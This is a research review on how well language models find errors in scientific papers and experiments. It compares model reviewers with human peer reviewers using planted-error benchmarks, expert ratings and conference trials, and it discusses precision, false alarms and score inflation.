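# Language-model reviewers as aids and hazards for human checking of experiments

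## What checking an experiment involves, and how well people do it unaided

Science relies on peer review to catch mistakes. Other specialists read a study and judge whether it is correct and worth publishing. Researchers now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to run experiments and write papers, and reviewers, authors and conferences use them to look for faults. A model reviewer is a language model, with or without tools, that reads a paper, a program or a whole study and reports problems. A critique is one claim in its report that a specific thing in the work is wrong, missing or unsupported.

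Much of the demand for such help comes from the volume of research. In computer science, conferences review full papers and are often as important as journals are in other fields. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Research done by AI adds to the volume. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of AI agents (language models that work in a loop with access to tools) to work on optimization theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers expect will take them months to review. That is their estimate of their own backlog, but they also cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech.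 Among those who save time by using AI, 46% spend over a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

### Four questions about one experiment

In an invented but ordinary case, a team trains an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The team claims that removing blurry pictures from the training data raises accuracy on a standard test set from 81% to 84%. It reports the 84% as the average of five training runs that differ only in their random starting values. Someone checking this claim has four questions to ask.

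1. Is the design sound? The comparison is fair only if the team tuned both classifiers with equal effort and kept the test pictures out of the training data.
2. Does the code do what the paper describes? The authors may write that they filtered the training pictures, while their script also drops blurry pictures from the test set. The test then gets easier, and accuracy rises for a reason that has nothing to do with better training.
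3. Do the numbers follow from the runs? The logs may show accuracies of 81, 82, 82, 83 and 84%, which average 82.4%. In that case the authors have printed their best run as if it were the mean.
4. Do the conclusions follow from the numbers? A gain on one test set does not show that filtering helps image classifiers in general.

A study can pass three of these four checks and fail the other. A careful reader needs only the paper to judge much of the design and nearly all of the reasoning from numbers to conclusions. The other two checks require the code, data, logs and raw outputs behind the reported results. Ordinary conference review seldom covers these materials. ICML asked its 2026 reviewers to read the whole body of a paper, but not necessarily the appendices or the supplementary material, where authors usually put their code.

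Errors introduced between running an experiment and publishing its numbers are common enough to matter. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) cites work that found 18% of statistical results in psychology journals were incorrectly reported. Inconsistent p-values (a p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) affected the conclusion in one in eight cases.

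Three kinds of model tool address these questions, and none of them covers all four.

In paper review, the simplest kind, a user gives the model the text of a paper and asks for its faults. The model can question the design and conclusions as far as the paper describes them, and it can notice a table that contradicts the text. It cannot find the misplaced blur filter, because the paper's sentence about filtering is sensible. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes an intended use in which the model points to suspicious passages and a human reviewer focuses limited attention on verifying them.

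In code critique, the model reads the program, ideally alongside the authors' description of it. The misplaced filter is visible in the code, as are some design faults, such as test pictures that leak into the training set. The model cannot establish by reading whether this program, with these settings, produced the published table.

Rerunning a study checks more directly whether its code produces the reported results. An agent with access to a computer runs the code from the study's artifacts and compares the output with the paper. If the paper reports 84% accuracy, five fresh runs that average about 82.4% would cast doubt on that figure. But a faithful rerun also repeats every fault in the code. If the script inflates accuracy by filtering the test set, the rerun will too, so a matching result does not verify the design or the code.

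### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

Three numbers describe how well a checker performs, whether human or machine. Recall is the share of real errors it finds. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors. An item may be a paper, a passage or a piece of code, and figures for different kinds of item are not comparable.

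Precision is the measure a busy person notices most, and it depends not only on the tool but also on how common errors are (the base rate). Suppose that 10% of items are faulty, and that a tool has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%. For 1,000 items, the counts are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound items | 180 | 720 | 900 |
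| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Only 60 of the 240 flags are right, a precision of 25%. Someone who follows up every flag will find nothing wrong three times out of four. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f,

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

By the formula, perfect recall with the same false-positive rate would raise precision only to 36%, while halving the false-positive rate to 10% with recall still at 60% would raise it to 40%. The same tool would reach 75% precision on a collection in which half the items are faulty, so a test set with many errors makes a tool look more precise than it will be in use. Of the 760 items that the tool passed, 40 are faulty, or about 5%, so an item that passes is roughly half as likely to be faulty as an unchecked one.

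Measuring how well reviewers find errors requires knowing where the errors are. Researchers usually plant known mistakes in a paper or program and see whether a reviewer finds them. This measures recall well but precision less well, because the paper may also contain real mistakes that nobody planted, and a reviewer who reports one appears to be wrong. Xi and colleagues faced this problem when they built their test for models, and they planted errors only in papers that ICML had already accepted, partly to reduce the chance of penalizing a model for finding a real mistake.

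### What human reviewers find

Researchers tested human reviewers with planted errors long before model reviewers existed. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Over the study period, every reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%). They averaged 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of journal peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. It also reports that individual results varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors on the first paper.

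Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it, compared with less than 40% of those who did not. Finding a serious fault presumably leads people to reject, but people already inclined to reject may also read more carefully, and the comparison cannot separate these two effects.

Training did little to help reviewers find errors. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes open review, both trained groups at first found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the advantage was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, which pools evidence on medical questions, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded only that it "may slightly improve" error detection.

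Reviewers do no better at finding authors' real errors than planted ones, at least in reporting. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials. There is less evidence for machine learning. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major conference in the field in which one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. That figure depends heavily on how well hidden the flaw was, so it does not show that reviewers catch only 1% of flaws in general.

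Reviewers may miss errors partly because they have to judge novelty, importance, clarity and correctness in one reading. Xi and colleagues cite research by Lane and colleagues (2024) in which evaluating several criteria at once could lower the quality of judgment on each. Journals and conferences also use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each found 29% of the errors independently, together they would find about 64%. Real panels will probably find fewer, because some errors are easier to spot and reviewers will tend to find the same ones, as they did with biased randomization.

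An individual reviewer finds roughly 30% of the major errors in a manuscript, an estimate that rests mainly on the *BMJ* trial. The trial mainly measured the quality of the reviews and the errors reviewers found, not how often they criticized something sound, so it gives no human false-positive rate to compare with a model's. The reviewers also worked from manuscripts, so the estimate applies to errors in design and conclusions and is little guide to how well people check whether code matches its description or numbers match their logs.

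### How many reviews models already write

A reviewer who has a model's output works under different conditions from those in the *BMJ* trial. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid's wrong advice or to miss what the aid did not flag. Kim and colleagues cite signs of such overreliance on AI in other kinds of work, and say the risk is not well understood in peer review.

The best-known estimate of how common model-written reviews have become comes from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran the software on reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) gives the rest of the breakdown: 43% entirely human,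 22% lightly edited by AI, 9% moderately edited and 4% heavily edited.

Pangram has a commercial interest in the finding, but it ran a sensible control. On ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was in general use, its software never classed a human review as fully generated. It is harder to distinguish a review that a model wrote from one that a person wrote and a model polished. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors frequently classed polished human reviews as machine-written. ICLR's organizers ran two detectors over all 76,139 reviews, called the accuracy of such systems "far from perfect", and did not publish the share classed as AI-generated. Emi argues that reviewers are delegating judgment as well as wording to models, because reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. That pattern would also appear if lenient reviewers were more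 likely to use a model.

An academic study using a different detector found a similar order of magnitude. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on human reviews from 2021 and on reviews generated by a single model, DeepSeek Reasoner. It flagged 2 of 1,937 sampled ICLR reviews for 2022, none for 2023, 7% for 2024 and 20% for 2025. The 2025 share for the journal *Nature Communications* was 12%. The near-zero counts in the early years suggest few false alarms. It is unknown how many reviews by other models the classifier misses, and Shen and Wang think their percentages understate AI assistance.

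The most recent figures come from ICML 2026, where some reviewers were banned from using language models and others could use them to understand papers and polish text. Kim and colleagues, again using Pangram's detector, estimated that 52.2% of reviews were human-written under the ban and 37.0% under the looser policy. In their anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban reported using a model anyway. Reviewers may underreport, and those who answered may differ from those who did not. The ban also allowed inadvertent use through spelling and grammar checkers, which a detector could well pick up.

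Enforcement caught far fewer cases. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that ICML used watermarked PDFs to detect model use. The conference flagged about 1% of all reviews as violations by people who had agreed to the ban, and rejected 497 papers as a result. The paper also notes that the AAAI conference officially supplied model reviews alongside human ones in 2026.

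## How a language-model paper reviewer works and what experts make of its criticisms

AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, ran the first conference-wide trial of an official model reviewer for its 2026 meeting. Between August and November 2025, each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled review from a language model and at least two from people. The model gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), who built and ran the system, describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*.

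### From PDF to finished review

The system's only input was the paper, as a PDF. In early tests the model misread equations and tables in the PDFs, so a text-recognition program first converted each paper to plain text with the formulas and tables marked up. The model then read both the PDF and the text. Every stage used GPT-5, the most capable OpenAI model available at the time. OpenAI has since replaced it with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

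GPT-5 went through each paper five times, with new instructions each time and its earlier notes in view.

1. Story: do the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the evidence fit together?
2. Presentation: can a researcher follow the paper?
3. Evaluations: are the comparisons, data, measures and statistics adequate?
4. Correctness: do the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables hold up?
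5. Significance: how does the work compare with related published research?

To assess evaluations and correctness, the model could write and run short Python programs, for instance to recompute an average or try out a formula. It could not test the authors' software, because the system never received any. To assess significance, it could search the web.

After the fifth pass, GPT-5 combined its notes into a draft. It then checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and wrote a final version with a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references. A second model, o4-mini, screened the reviews for leaked author names, offensive wording, bias and missing parts, and people inspected whatever it flagged. o4-mini did not have the papers, so it could not catch false criticisms.

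The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. Invented references were rare. Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 sampled reviews and found one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

### What AAAI's benchmark and survey measured

To test error detection, the team had GPT-5.4 plant 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system with a single prompt that asked for a review. Another model judged whether each review had identified the planted error. Two people checked 40 of these judgments and agreed with all but one. Two people also examined a sample of 35 planted errors and decided whether each was a valid error that a reviewer should report.

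| Kind of planted error | Errors | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system | Sampled errors that both people called valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

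Splitting the review into stages raised recall from 43% to 64%. The significance stage caught 53% of the significance errors, but the finished reviews included only 45%, so some findings were lost before the final text. The last column weakens the overall figure, because over a third of the sampled errors were too minor or too doubtful for both checkers to accept. The correctness row is more trustworthy, though it comes from a sample of seven. The benchmark also gives no false-positive rate, and a review that names the planted error gets full credit no matter how many false complaints it contains.

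The conference also surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about model reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated each review on a scale from −2 to 2. Model reviews scored better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage (0.67 points) on accurately identifying technical errors. On the other three, respondents found model reviews more likely to overemphasize minor issues, contain technical errors and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions. About 54% called the model reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the model had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

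These survey answers measure what people thought of the reviews, not how many errors the reviews found. They can't reflect a fault that the model, the human reviewers and the authors all missed. A reader who doesn't check a false criticism can also mistake it for a correct one.

Other reasons for caution are that people chose whether to respond and knew which review came from the model. Authors may also have judged the model reviews more kindly because, unlike the human reviews, they came without ratings that could get a paper rejected. Authors did favour the model reviews more strongly than committee members did.

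### Why agreement with human scores is a weak test

Many studies of model reviewers compare the model's scores or verdicts with those of human reviewers, but human reviewers often disagree about the same paper. In 2014, the program chairs of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a major machine-learning conference, measured this disagreement by sending 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment as chairs in 2021 and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures as 49.5% and 50.6%.

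The disagreement looks milder when counted over all submissions, at 25.9% in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026). The two ways of counting are consistent. Suppose two committees each accept 26 of 100 papers and have 13 in common. They disagree on 26 papers, about a quarter, yet each has rejected half of the other's choices. Two committees choosing at random would have about seven papers in common, so real committees do better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The 2014 chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, later used a simulation to trace the inconsistency to the subjectivity of reviewers' assessments in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). A model that reproduces such scores may have learned reviewers' tastes without learning to find errors.

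Some measures of agreement also reward a reviewer for avoiding extremes. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured agreement on 504 ICLR 2026 papers as one minus the distance between a reviewer's score and the average of the other human reviewers' scores, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with the human reviewers was 0.882, higher than their agreement with one another, which was 0.835. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell below the human figure. If three people give a paper 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, their average agreement is 0.80. A program that gives every paper 0.5 without reading it would get 0.93 on that paper.

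Real models show some of this caution. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the human reviewers of 300 ICLR submissions. The models used a narrower part of the rating scale than the humans did. All three gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none reproduced the human distinction between ordinary accepted papers, presented as posters, and the select few presented as talks.

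### Forty-five scientists rate individual critiques

Kim, Yoon and colleagues had experts judge each critique instead of using scores. Their study, published in May 2026, covers 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the human reviews, and the papers' authors had posted their manuscripts before review, so models and people could assess the same version. The team recruited 45 scientists in matching fields, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 critiques.

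GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the model reviews. All three now have newer versions, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model worked as an agent that could open the manuscript, supplementary files, figures and any submitted code, run commands and search the web. The researchers blocked the publisher's sites so that the models could not find the published reviews. They asked each model for up to five critiques per paper, supported by quotations from the manuscript, the code or outside sources.

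The scientists rated critiques in a cascade, in which each question depends on the answer to the one before.

1. Correctness: does the problem exist in the paper, and does the critique state it clearly?
2. Significance, for correct critiques only: is the point significant (2), marginal (1) or not worth raising (0)?
3. Evidence, for correct critiques that are at least marginal: does the evidence given support the point?

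A critique passes all three tests if it is correct, gets the top mark for significance and has enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper as reference points.

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
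| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than the top-rated human on the combined measure (p = 0.009), and the other two models' scores did not differ significantly from the human's. All three models made more mistakes than that human. About 14% of GPT-5.2's critiques and 18% of Gemini's were incorrect or unclear, compared with 8% of the human's. The models made up for this on the combined measure because their correct critiques were more often about something important. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the top-rated human's on 49% of papers.

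The models could list at most five critiques per paper and averaged about four, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged nearly nine. The limit may have helped the models, because a reviewer who can list only five points will leave out the weaker ones, which raises the share that pass. Kim, Yoon and colleagues instead regard it as a stricter bar for the models. The top-rated human reviewers had 544 passes and GPT-5.2 had 259, counting a critique twice if two scientists rated it. An author would have received about twice as many good points from the top-rated human reviewer as from GPT-5.2, although a higher proportion of GPT-5.2's points were good.

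The experts' ratings are also uncertain. For 27 papers, a second scientist rated the critiques independently, and the two agreed on correctness 86% of the time. Since they called most critiques correct, they would have agreed on about 80% by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kim, Yoon and colleagues prefer another statistic that is more reliable when most ratings are the same, which is 0.82. On significance, the two scientists gave the same mark 60% of the time. The raters could probably also tell which critiques came from models, if only by their format, and the study does not show how much that influenced them.

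### What the models add, and where they go wrong

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also measured how often reviewers make the same point. They counted two critiques as similar if both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper, and used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs after testing it against 164 pairs that people had labelled. By this measure, 26% of the models' critiques (confidence interval 16% to 35%) matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists rated 82% of these extra critiques correct, and 48% passed all three tests.

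Two models made the same point in 21% of pairs of critiques, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so three model reviews offer fewer distinct opinions than three human ones. Together, the three models commented on the same parts of the paper as 83% of human critiques, but made the same complaint as only 46%. Replacing all the human reviewers with models would therefore lose about half of the humans' criticisms.

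The scientists' written comments show what kinds of mistake the models make. The researchers sorted 260 negative comments into 16 recurring weaknesses, and these five account for almost three quarters of them:

- ignorance of what is normal in the field (54 comments)
- demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46)
- claims that something was missing when the paper contained it (37)
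- repetition among the three models (28)
- vague or wordy reviews that recommended nothing definite (24)

One example of the first weakness is GPT-5.2's criticism that outsiders could not reproduce a particle-physics analysis from the published material. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN keeps them internally and the field does not expect authors to release them. Someone who wants to check the experiment might still find the criticism relevant, since the custom does not make the result any easier to verify.

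A plainer kind of error is claiming that a paper lacks something it contains. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript spends eight lines describing such a correction, including an equation. Kim, Yoon and colleagues attribute these errors to the way an agent condenses what it has read, and loses details, once the text exceeds what it can hold at once. Such criticisms waste the reader's time, because they sound plausible and the reader has to search the whole paper to refute them.

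The scientists most often praised the reviewers' attention to statistics and methods (45 comments), followed by their inspection of the submitted code (28). In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared a formula in the text with the algorithm and the source code, and showed that readers could not tell which of two versions of the method the authors had used. No other reviewer had checked this, and the expert who rated the critique admitted to not making such checks regularly because they take too long. Unlike the AAAI system, these agents could look for mismatches between a paper and its code, and 74% of the papers came with code.

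Because expert ratings are expensive, Kim, Yoon and colleagues also built an automatic benchmark, PeerReview Bench, which covers 78 of the papers and uses a model as the judge instead of experts. Here, precision is the share of a model's critiques that pass all three tests, and recall is the share of good human critiques that the model also makes. Low recall therefore means that a model differs from the human reviewers, who may themselves have missed errors. GPT-5.4 reached 94% precision but only 27% recall. Claude Opus 4.7 had 71% precision and 39% recall, almost the same as the older Claude Opus 4.5. Allowing GPT-5.4 fifteen critiques instead of five raised its recall to 42% with no loss of precision, so the lower limit explained part of its low recall.

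The precision figures are probably too high. The automatic judge passed 89% of GPT-5.2's critiques and 75% of Claude Opus 4.5's, while the scientists passed 60% and 53%. The slightly smaller set of papers is unlikely to explain such gaps. Kim, Yoon and colleagues list among the judge's failings its leniency toward technically detailed critiques, which are the kind these models write.

### Scores that lean toward acceptance

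AAAI withheld scores from its model reviews, but someone who asks a chatbot to write a conference review will usually get a score too. Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) published the largest collection of such reviews in *Gen-Review*. They imagined an honest but lazy reviewer who uploads a paper to a chatbot service and asks for a complete review. Using ChatPDF, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o models at the time, they generated 81,850 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2025. For each paper, they made a neutral request, a request for a positive review and a request for a negative one.

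Given the neutral request, the model wrote about 27,000 reviews. All but 35 gave scores above the threshold for acceptance, and those 35 gave a 5, just below it. The most common score was 8, a clear accept. The model's verdicts matched the conference's decisions only for accepted papers, which doesn't show good judgment because the model recommended accepting almost everything. The score depended more on the request than on the paper. When asked for a negative review, the model rejected every paper, although that request differed from the neutral one by a single word, used twice.

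GPT-4o is several generations old, and later models vary in how they score papers. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (August 2026), human reviewers gave a set of ICLR papers an average of 4.3, while GPT-5 gave 6.8 and models from the Llama and Qwen families gave 7.9. Human scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by 1.53 points on average, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5 and barely any difference for the Llama and Qwen models.

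In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS and found that most gave higher scores on average than human reviewers did. Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, had the largest gap, at 2.43 points. But GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored about half a point below the humans on both sets of ICLR papers, and its smaller version scored below them on all three sets. The choice of papers may explain part of why these two models scored below the humans. The researchers sampled equally from each grade of acceptance and from the rejections, so three quarters of their ICLR 2025 papers were accepted, which raises the human average. Even so, model reviewers are evidently not all lenient.

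*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) examined both the scores that models give and the errors they miss. It tested two models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, on 165 ICLR 2026 papers. Both models were already old. Pixtral Large dates from November 2024, and the Qwen series has since reached version 3.6. Human reviewers' average scores ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances, while the models, when given only the text, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers.

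Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, each error contradicting something else in the same paper. For example, an abstract might claim a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results still reported 2.25. The models found 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers, figures and claims. These figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show how much the wording of the request can matter.

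Providing the figures made the reviews worse. Scores rose, by up to 0.9 points for Qwen, and the models found fewer errors than from the text alone. Neither model reliably caught an error by checking it against the image. When they received no figures, half of their reviews described figures anyway, despite instructions to write "not assessable".

The authors' names and institutions did not affect the scores or the errors found, so prestige does not explain the generous marks. Alharbi also had Qwen act as editor, reading each manuscript with its pair of reviews and deciding whether to accept it. Qwen's decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time. Accepting every paper with an average model score of at least 6 matched them equally often. Because average scores were above 7 in every group, that rule would have accepted nearly every paper.

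## How many errors in papers language models find

Researchers test how well models find errors by planting errors in sound papers, as the teams behind the *BMJ* trial and AAAI's benchmark did, or by collecting papers whose authors later admitted a mistake.

When researchers plant errors in papers, they know exactly what is wrong and where, and they can produce hundreds of cases with little effort. But a language model usually writes the errors, which may not resemble the ones people make. Clumsy edits can also be easier to spot than real mistakes. In *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), people rated 50 planted contradictions and judged that 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences. Some researchers discard the errors that models find too easily, which makes the test harder. A planted-error score therefore depends a good deal on how the researchers chose the errors.

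Admitted errors are real, but a collection of them leaves out every unnoticed mistake. Authors also tend to explain their mistakes briefly. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, started from 6,018 papers that their authors had apparently withdrawn from the arXiv preprint site because of critical errors. They kept 1,225. The rest had vague explanations, were duplicates, or contained errors that nobody could detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code.

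### Planted errors

Xi and colleagues built their FLAWS test from papers accepted at ICML 2025. Either GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that one claim no longer held. A fresh copy of the same model, told that there was an error, then searched for it, and the researchers discarded the errors it found. Only 468 of the 9,154 errors that GPT-5 wrote passed this and the other filters. The final test has 713 papers with one error each.

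Five models received the papers as PDFs and listed up to ten suspect passages, the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, with the error first on its list for 9% of the papers and somewhere on the list for 39.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last at 19.8%, but it usually named only four passages, while GPT-5 named nine. When only the first three passages are counted, the gap shrinks to 19.2% for GPT-5 against 15.7% for Gemini. The automatic scoring matched the judgment of human annotators in 246 of 253 cases. The scores are low partly because Xi and colleagues had removed the errors that a model could easily find.

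In *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 220 papers chosen for talks at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025. After they filtered out failed or implausible edits, more than ten errors per paper remained. On the 46 NeurIPS papers, GPT-5 found 51% of the errors in a single reading and 62% when it went through each paper section by section with notes on the whole document in view.

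Tests of newer models on psychology papers gave similar results. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers. The first set of errors was too easy to find, so he began deleting text as well as altering it. For example, he removed a sentence from one paper explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers |
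|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink (commercial service) | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial service) | 30 | 125 |

Together, the systems Litvak tested caught 93 errors. He warns against reading much into differences of a few errors, and he checked only some of the planted errors and scores by hand. He also notes that the best setup in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight fields.

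GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors and made about 51 comments per paper, or roughly seven for every error it caught. Nobody checked whether the other comments were right, so the test didn't measure its precision.

### Errors graded by severity

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, varied the severity of the errors and also had each system review clean copies of the papers. They used 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the models' training cut-offs. Language models planted 357 errors in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general content, with at most four errors per copy. A subtle numerical error might be a second decimal place that differs between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100.

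Each model reviewed the papers twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table gives the share of planted errors found.

| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
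| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |

Blatant errors were easier to find than subtle ones, although the best systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. Two small open models trained for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

Tools helped only when the instructions called for them. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and open files, used Claude Opus 4.7 as its model. Given the one-sentence request, it only read the PDF and replied, and it found 29% of the astrophysics errors, fewer than the same model found without tools. Given the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts across the astrophysics reviews and found 61% of the errors.

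The team also tested its own reviewer, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, checks calculations with code, and always retrieves the cited papers. It found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 77% in the machine learning papers. GPT-5.5 with a shorter version of the detailed instructions came within two percentage points of Skepthical in both fields.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of flags on the clean copies were clearly false. Flags for mathematical errors were far less reliable. Pooled across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

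These figures probably understate how many false alarms a reader would see. Before judging, a model set aside points that were uncertain or open to interpretation, and flags the judges could not settle did not count as false. Skepthical's own mathematics module decided which mathematical flags were right, so its low share of false flags (3% to 4%) is not an independent result. The judges of the other flags were also mostly models, and a person checked the detection scores for only one paper.

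### Errors that authors admitted

In 2025, language models performed poorly at finding real errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 91 errors in 83 papers, all confirmed by the papers' own authors or by retraction notices. No model tested exceeded 21.1% recall or 6.1% precision.

Newer models do better on at least part of the SPOT set. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 SPOT errors in equations and proofs. This test left out the set's many image faults, such as duplicated figures, so its recall can't be compared directly with earlier recall on the full set.

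Zhang and Abernethy asked five models for up to five critical problems in each of 245 withdrawn papers, most of them in mathematics or physics. OpenAI's o3 named the admitted error in 48% of the papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 11%. Claude reported no problems in 65% of the papers. It named the admitted error in 24% when it received the source text behind the PDFs, so some of its failures came from the file format.

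Teo and colleagues tested complete review systems on the same collection of withdrawn papers and on 1,164 contradictions they had planted in conference papers. Their own system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claim. On the withdrawn papers, it identified only 16% of the admitted errors, or 26% under a looser rule that accepted similar complaints. Three older systems scored between 2% and 9% under the strict rule. Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, but the change of field could also explain part of the drop, since these systems were designed for machine-learning papers.

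Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, looked for errors that nobody had reported. They built a checker in which one copy of GPT-5 lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second copy removes false alarms. In 2,500 published machine-learning papers, it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of the papers.

To verify the flags, the researchers took 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake. They divided the papers among themselves, judged all 316 flags, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. They were judging their own tool, and the papers' authors did not decide which flags were correct. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The researchers considered 86 of them potentially serious, and these account for about 27% of all the flags.

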